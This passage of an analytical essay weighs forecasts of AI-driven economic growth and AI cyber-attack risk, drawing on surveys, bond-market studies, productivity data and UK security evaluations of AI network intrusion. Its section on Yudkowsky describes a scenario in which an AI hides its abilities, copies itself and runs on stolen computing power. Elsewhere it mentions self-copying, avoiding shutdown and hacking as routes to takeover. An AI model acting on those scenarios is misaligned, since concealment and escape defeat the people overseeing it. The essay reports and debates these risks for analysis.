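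### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
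5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Fast automation depends on firms using AI as well as developers building it. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, described in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but firms don't use it for everything it can do, and GDP is only 8.3% higher than without AI. Annual growth reaches 15% only in the "extreme" scenario, where AI improves itself and businesses adopt it very quickly. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the extreme figure sounds far-fetched, though he thinks it follows if the technology keeps improving.

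The condition about spending explains how an explosion in capability could leave GDP growth fairly modest. GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each kind of product, weighted by how much people spend on it. If half of all spending goes on automated products whose output grows by 30% a year, and the other half on things whose output doesn't grow, GDP grows by 15%. If the automated products then become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on them, GDP growth drops to 3%, even though their output still grows by 30% a year. People might spend the rest on housing, where land is scarce, or on services they want from other people. Moll and Imas add that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits, so it could understate how well off people are.

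If AI reduces wages, businesses will have trouble finding buyers unless rich owners spend the money instead, as Drago and Laine expect. But investors have to believe in advance that somebody will buy, and at 15% annual growth, sales would have to double every five years.

Cyberattacks look like a weaker obstacle. An attack that halted the entire economy for a week would cost about 2% of a year's output, and growth could resume afterwards. Attacks would keep growth in single digits only if they did enormous damage year after year, or frightened firms into keeping AI away from anything important.

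The requirement that all five hold may be too strict. The self-running machines described earlier brought growth of 15% without any inventions, so explosive research is necessary only when automation is incomplete or the machines cost too much. The assumptions also depend on one another, as the premises about loss of control do, because AI that could do all research would probably be good at much other work.

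Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. (Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to allow for "economic doublings" when imagining the 2030s.) A programmer whose work has changed completely in a year may forget how little a plumber's has changed. Economists risk expecting too little, because nearly all their evidence comes from machines that could do only a few things.

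Moll has bet money on his view, though Imas has no stake in the bet. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest quarterly level from a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

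MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side may think the chance is much higher, since it accepted these odds even though extra money would be worth less to its members in a world that was rapidly becoming rich. The bet also sets a higher threshold than the article by Moll and Imas. If growth reached 12%, the article would have been wrong about double-digit growth, but Moll would still win the bet.

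### Robots, and AI that removes its own bottlenecks

Many of the tasks that hold back a growth explosion are physical, so one reply to Moll and Imas is that robots will do them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which take up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Language models or robots could do at least some version of about 80% of all work. If they did all of that work at no cost, output in the simple example would rise fivefold, or 25-fold if the displaced workers moved to the other 20%.

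Anthropic finds that robots are currently cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fell as they have in the past. This is strong evidence against today's robots driving explosive economic growth, but the forecast depends on the price trend continuing.

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). The price almost halved each year, though part of the drop could come from selling simpler models. AI is also making robots much easier to instruct. OpenAI's Astra was not designed to control machines, but when connected to a robotic arm it could teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

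A low price helps only if the robot can do the job all day. Hindustan Times notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot recently ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has, but that it is still very difficult for robots to pick up a Coke can. The most impressive demonstrations involve jobs that take a person a few minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours. The article predicts that the remaining problems will take many years to solve, and possibly decades.

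People who expect an explosion can answer that this estimate assumes human engineers. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". If millions of AI researchers worked on robot hands, past progress in robotics would be a poor guide to how long good ones would take to build.

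This reply is persuasive when the bottleneck is not knowing how to do something. It is weaker when the bottleneck is waiting, as in drug trials, and weaker still when it is laws or tastes. An AI could design a robot nurse, but it couldn't make patients want one. Restrepo would add that much of the work left to people may be inessential, and so not a bottleneck. Even a permanent bottleneck wouldn't rule out a transformation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, but incomes could multiply several times before that happens.

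Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. That would be a step towards the self-running machines that grow by 15% a year. For the whole process to run without people, though, machines would also have to mine the metal, make the chips and motors, and repair the power station.

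## What forecasts, markets and economic data show so far

Growth models can predict almost any future, because nobody has measured their most important parameters well. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead asked people what they expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

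### What economists expect from much better AI

Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by 2030, choosing among three scenarios. AI counted as having an ability only if it could match people's current cost and reliability. The scenarios did not specify how much firms would use AI. Respondents then forecast economic growth in each scenario.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
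|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people do them; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Taking all the possibilities into account, economists gave a median forecast of 2.5% economic growth a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Most government and private forecasts for the late 2020s are about 2%. The difference suggests that economists, who think substantial progress in AI is more likely than not, expect it to add perhaps half a percentage point to growth. In their written answers, they mentioned that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and they also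 mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy.

The 3.3% figure is limited evidence of how much AI could raise growth, because AI that reaches the rapid scenario only in 2030 has hardly any time to affect growth before then. By the late 2040s it would have had almost 20 years, but the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario. The AI experts expect 5.3%, which is also far below the 30% that some people in the industry predict.

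Economists expect that rapid AI progress would make the country more unequal, but that most people would keep their livelihoods. In that scenario, their median forecasts for 2050 have the labour share of income falling from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households owning 80% of the country's wealth, the highest share since the late 1930s. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62% to 55%, but the typical household's income, after inflation, rises from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000.

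The economists were much less certain than their median forecasts suggest. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers and found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. That outcome would be much closer to the collapse in demand for workers that Korinek and Suh model.

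The survey has limitations. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. The website also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. The survey closed months before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture or METR reported a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. However, newer evidence of progress might not change the economic forecasts much, since a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made nearly the same forecasts for the economy.

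### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham collected published growth forecasts and grouped the forecasters as AI insiders or economists. As Asterisk describes his chart, almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, while insiders expect much more, in some cases 30. The forecasts in the table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points to 30 from a model by Epoch AI. Between them are 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, and 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs.

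Some of that gap does not reflect disagreement. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch's model, does not personally predict 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18%, also in the table, assumes that machines could do every task within 20 years.

Cunningham concluded that the two groups disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". If so, an economist who came to believe that AI would soon outperform people would also forecast explosive growth. Karger and colleagues tested this idea by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounted for about 79% of the variation, and disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario accounted for another 16%. Individuals' own uncertainty about which scenario would occur accounted for 5%, and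 disagreement between economists about which was likely accounted for only 0.3%. The figures for the late 2040s are similar.

To see where this result comes from, suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. Both expect growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are then 2.4% and 2.6%, so their large disagreement about AI progress has almost no effect on their growth forecasts. If both thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, their forecasts would be 3.8% and 9.3%.

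Disagreement about the pace of AI matters little among economists because nearly all of them think even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. This counts against the simple version of Cunningham's claim, since the economists were imagining AI that beats people at most tasks and still forecast growth below 4%. But the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's capabilities, so one person may picture AI slightly better than a good employee while another pictures superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics, though they think the effect was small because people's written explanations described broadly similar worlds. The problem is probably larger among AI insiders, because many of them have superintelligence in mind.

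### Long arguments that changed few minds

Reading each other's reasoning did not bring superforecasters and AI experts closer together on the chance of very fast economic growth in a 2022 project. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster initially gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. Participants read each other's reasoning and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the superforecasters' median had dropped to 2.5%, and the AI experts' was still 25%.

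The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more intensive version in spring 2023. Over eight weeks, 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The institute reports that the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

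Both the sceptics and the worried group gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Eight weeks of discussion was little time to change such general assumptions.

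Some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked. Both groups did badly on AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But across all 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy also had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw. This record is a good reason to discount superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about how that improvement will affect the world.

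### Why bond prices are hard to read

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might reveal more than a survey. AI companies' share prices are a poor guide because they depend on those companies' profits. Fear of AI could even raise them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) instead examines US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

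A bond's *yield* is the yearly return that a buyer gets by holding it until the government repays it. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so the government must offer a higher yield to borrow from that person. The same goes for someone who expects to be dead. In the simplest version of the theory,

> real yield = impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × expected growth in spending

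where "real" means after inflation, and an extreme outcome is either human extinction or such plenty that money no longer matters. The 2 reflects an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If investors became certain that growth would rise from 2% to 10%, real yields would rise by 16 percentage points. Fear of extinction would raise them too. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more and so lowers yields.

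Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 releases of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The pattern persisted after removing any three releases. It also persisted after allowing for other economic news, although with 30 releases in about three years, some coincidence is hard to exclude.

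Taken literally, the formula implies that a typical model release made investors expect spending to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered the annual probability they assign to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It isn't obvious why investors would react to a better model in either way.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron offer the more optimistic explanation that growth makes government debt safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points a year would raise the value of existing US debt by $1.3 trillion, which would lower its yield.

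Andrews and Farboodi also mention a gloomier possibility. If AI enriches shareholders while other people expect to lose income, those people may save more and buy safe bonds, which lowers yields even though the overall economy is growing faster. That is roughly what Drago and Laine would predict. But in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has established this.

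Falling yields therefore fit both optimism and pessimism about growth. The study does establish fairly well that investors treat new models as news for the whole economy. Yields also did not rise by anything like 16 points, so investors as a group were evidently not confident, up to the end of 2025, that their own spending was about to grow at 10% a year.

### Investment and productivity

So far, building AI has affected the American economy more than using it has. In a mid-2026 review of the evidence, Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues describe a steep rise in spending on data centres. This spending has raised the prices of memory chips and other components, which, together with higher software prices, have pushed up overall inflation. Adoption is growing quickly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still think large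 and lasting productivity gains are likely.

The data-centre building boom makes GDP harder to interpret, because a data centre adds to GDP during construction whether or not it later proves useful.

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from using AI have already begun. He puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He explains this with a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips while firms reorganise and retrain, then climbs. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure may account for much of the growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly began before the current wave of AI. The extra 1.3 points are also not far outside the usual year-to-year variation,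 so one good year can't settle the matter. A weakness of the J-curve argument is that it treats disappointing figures as a sign of gains to come.

The effect should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI agents early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With three successive generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%. This fits Narayanan's claim that people still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

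Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy depend heavily on the choice of measure. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) sets out to estimate this effect for software engineering. Suppose, purely for illustration, that programming makes up 2% of GDP. If each programmer produces 180% more, each unit of software costs 64% less, and Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 1.3% of GDP. If each produces 30% more, the saving is 23% and the gain is under 0.5%. Neither figure includes the value of entirely new software, which could be larger than the gain from these savings.

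### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. The gap was 13% in the first version of the study a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

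AI could plausibly have caused this gap, since firms may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss people they know, and beginners often do the routine work that a language model does best. But the gap opened at about the same time as other changes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back.

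Evidence from Denmark counts against the AI explanation. Karger and colleagues cite work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found similar declines among young Danish workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be steepest in the firms that use it. This test is imperfect, since employees use chatbots without telling their managers and a firm may stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI later, but it is better than comparing occupations.

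Other studies have mixed results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. But Karger and colleagues also cite Gimbel and colleagues (2025), who found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable. They also cite Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026), who found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the American economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen, as they normally would if firms simply needed fewer workers.

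Young people in jobs exposed to AI are probably having a harder time, but it is uncertain how much of this AI has caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the finding would fit several forecasts, because beginners' work is a natural place for automation to start, whether it stops at Acemoglu's 5% of tasks or goes much further.

### How little small effects can settle

Small effects by now are what Acemoglu predicted, but also what many people who expect an explosion of growth in the 2030s predicted. Suppose the economic-insignificance view gave a 90% chance to effects as small as those seen by the end of 2026, while the view that AI will transform the economy within 15 years gave them 75%. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should multiply the odds by the ratio of those chances:

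> 50 : 50 becomes 50 × 90 : 50 × 75, or about 55 : 45

Someone who began 90% confident in the economic-insignificance view should now be 92% confident, and someone who began at 10% should be at 12%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they are almost as far apart as before. The Asterisk article gives much the same explanation for the failed attempts at persuasion.

Three independent observations of this strength would shift even odds to 63:37. Weak effects on productivity, wages and employment would shift them less because they are not independent. All three partly reflect how little most firms use AI so far.

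The same evidence counts much more strongly against a forecast of a boom by 2026, because statistics can test a forecast sooner when its date is earlier. If such a forecast implied only a 20% chance of effects this small, even odds would shift to 82:18 in favour of the economic-insignificance view.

Productivity statistics will eventually show whether the larger or the smaller predictions are closer to the truth. If yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its average over *n* years has a standard deviation of 1/√*n* percentage points. An effect of *e* percentage points on yearly growth would therefore equal two standard deviations after (2/*e*)² years.

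| Prediction | Extra growth a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | about 800 |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | about 180 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | about 9 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | about 2 |

These are minimum waits because they assume that the effect starts at full strength and that everyone knows what growth would have been without AI. Goldman's 1.5 points also apply only after most businesses have adopted AI. But a few years of very high growth would refute Acemoglu's forecast.

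Growth would be a more decisive test if AI were plainly capable of most work. If AI reached the rapid scenario by 2030 and growth was still below 4% in 2035, that would be strong evidence that bottlenecks hold the economy back. If one side had given this result an 80% chance and the other 10%, someone who had thought the two sides equally likely to be right would now give the first about an 89% chance of being right. Slow growth alongside mediocre AI would be much weaker evidence, because both sides expect it.

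Some signs could appear sooner. If software releases began to rise as fast as the amount of code, the human bottleneck in programming would be easing. If the employment gap spread to experienced workers and was widest in the firms that use AI most, interest rates would no longer explain it well. A rise of several percentage points in real bond yields, without a crisis in government finances, would suggest that investors had begun to expect either very fast growth or disaster.

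These signs would do little to settle the argument about catastrophe. The 22 participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. Questions about near-term economic effects were weak candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of such abilities would persuade them more than theory had. Even so, the participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

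## Whether AI could be ruinous before it transforms the economy

AI has barely changed the economy so far, and many people find this reassuring. Whether they are right to depends on what each kind of disaster requires in order to happen.

AI could cause ruin by replacing labour only if most employers bought it and reorganised around it. Wages, employment and tax revenue would probably change for years before most people lost their bargaining power, so small economic effects are a good reason not to expect this kind of ruin soon.

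Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, requires only one attacker with access to a capable model. Suppose, for illustration, that AI enables 100 groups to attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. GDP reflects the activity of millions of firms, so 100 groups would have no visible effect on it before an attack.

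Loss of control could begin inside an AI company that uses its own models for research, before it sells them to any customer. OpenAI already takes precautions at this stage. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it, and monitoring that covers the model's written reasoning.

### Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end

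Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the economy to look normal until just before everyone dies. In an online chat on 14 September 2021, he commented line by line on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano that described a scenario in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", after which the AI turns the world into paperclips. His research institute, MIRI (2021), published the transcript of his discussion with Christiano that November.

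He thinks laws and institutions keep GDP close to its trend however advanced the technology becomes. He wrote that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. He expected this to continue until an AI was capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy.

Yudkowsky also thinks a small gain in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well because its operators would otherwise catch it, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would be free to misbehave. In one scenario he sketches, a company uses AI to improve AI, and the improved version works out that it should conceal its abilities. It then builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, which continues the research on stolen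 computing power.

Christiano predicted that the economy would change first, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. He thought a slightly weaker AI would exist before an incredibly powerful one, and that the weaker AI would already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano's essay had already addressed this example, arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make each AI more useful than the last, so AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly.

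Both have been partly right so far. AI's abilities have grown in visible steps, with many alarming incidents, while GDP has stayed close to its trend. Christiano now sees a high risk of an AI takeover by late 2029, which leaves less time for an economic warning. For world output to double in the four years before that, growth would have to jump almost immediately to about 25% a year.

The "3 seconds" is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI could secretly build microscopic machines capable of killing everyone. If the AI needed factories, experiments and deliveries, it would need help from many people or robots, and somebody might notice, though they would be more likely to notice strange orders or missing computing power than a change in GDP.

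O'Neill and colleagues plot Yudkowsky's forecast and Acemoglu's on the same chart of possible futures for world GDP. The forecasts differ sharply, but both predict ordinary growth for now, so ordinary growth isn't evidence for one over the other. Yudkowsky's forecast is also weak because almost no economic data could count against it.

### Accepting slow growth and still fearing attacks

Someone can worry about catastrophe without sharing Yudkowsky's views on superintelligence. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology one of the wisest things he has read about AI. He agrees that the economic evidence fits it, since growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable. But he then asks what happens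 if the essay is wrong, and contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses".

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields because it develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. His main examples are cyber and biological attacks. He thinks this danger justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

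They grant in their reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so their evidence about slow diffusion gives no reason to expect misuse to be slow. Their case for calm depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders (the *offence-defence balance*) and on how well society prepares.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems and can repair the flaws they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a while, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

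But the older tools only find flaws. A skilled person still had to use a flaw to break in and then find a way through the victim's network, and AI agents can increasingly do this work too. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scans. He says agents are cheap enough to examine anybody closely, so being small or obscure no longer protects an organisation.

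### Resilience or restricted access

Governments have two broad options for responding to the dangers Thompson fears. One is *nonproliferation*, restricting who gets powerful AI through measures such as export controls on chips, licences for developers, or bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The other is to invest in *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

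Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, largely because they think restrictions would fail to stop AI from spreading. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is feasible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. AI requires no equivalent material, and the methods for building it are widely known. If rivals can match the best models within months, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce has to keep tightening its rules, first on open-weight models and then on ordinary paid access. These rules would also burden AI companies' honest customers. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

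Training models to refuse harmful requests has limits too. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training, which also stop fraudsters who write their own emails. They add that restrictions could leave everyone dependent on a few approved models, so one flaw would affect every product built on them.

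Resilience requires lawmakers, agencies, hospitals, schools and thousands of companies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at organising this. They suspect that restrictions appeal to people partly because a president can impose them alone. Some measures that spread power, such as releasing open-weight models, could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend trying these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

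Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for rules against anticipated harm than for rules against demonstrated harm. This is sensible for biased hiring software, because people can observe the damage and correct it. But for an attack that could kill millions, waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting until the attack had happened. Their standard would therefore make it hard to justify almost any restriction meant to prevent ruin.

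The two policies can also support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access to a new model could help them prepare. A delay of a few months has little value unless defenders use it to repair their systems.

Restricting public access does little to prevent loss of control inside an AI company, because the company still has the model. When OpenAI assessed Astra before release, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. At that level, roughly, a model can attack many well-protected real systems without human help. Keeping such a model from the public would prevent misuse by outsiders, but its developer would still have to keep it contained.

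### What the attacks of late 2026 showed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network to test how well AI can break into computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

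The builders had not planted a route into this network. In the spring, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and much easier network test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The new attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168.

The models had several advantages that a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one important protection was disabled, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In September, the security company Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. Still, many real networks are less secure than AISI's. Peter Haigh of the National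 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

These results also suggest that keeping the best models from the public would delay attackers by about half a year, unless open-weight models fall further behind again. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, and expects them to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. According to AISI, the gap was six to ten months in 2025. Earlier this year, it cautioned that open models might take longer to match the most recent jumps.

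The attacks criminals have carried out so far are more encouraging for supporters of resilience. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The agency says AI has not made established security practice obsolete, but has reduced the margin for error at organisations that neglect the basics. It gives the familiar advice to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates quickly, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups.

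Many organisations have ignored this advice for years. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says, "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap." The British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Each organisation still has to fix its own weaknesses, though this money can help find them.

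AI also leaves organisations less time to repair security flaws. According to ITPro, Horne warns that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale that was once unimaginable. In Help Net Security, Haigh advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days.

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) quotes a maxim that helps explain why many organisations can't work that fast: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." An attacker can start using a new model the afternoon it is released. A hospital has to find money, get approval, test the repair and avoid shutting down equipment that patients need. Roth notes that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a system offline can take an hour.

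Slow adoption poses a serious difficulty for the normal technology view. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they will also be slow to adopt defences against it. The delays that keep AI's economic effect small could therefore leave society more vulnerable to attackers, who don't face those delays. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences won't improve without investment and planning, but their examples of defenders eventually prevailing include periods when attackers had the advantage, and such periods are more dangerous when attacks are more powerful.

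Most cyberattacks are far from ruinous. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, and Britain continued to function. A long attack on power or water supplies could kill many people, but engineers can usually restore computers from backups. Cyber ability may matter more for loss of control, because Christiano lists hacking among the ways AI could take over.

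### Why biological attacks are different

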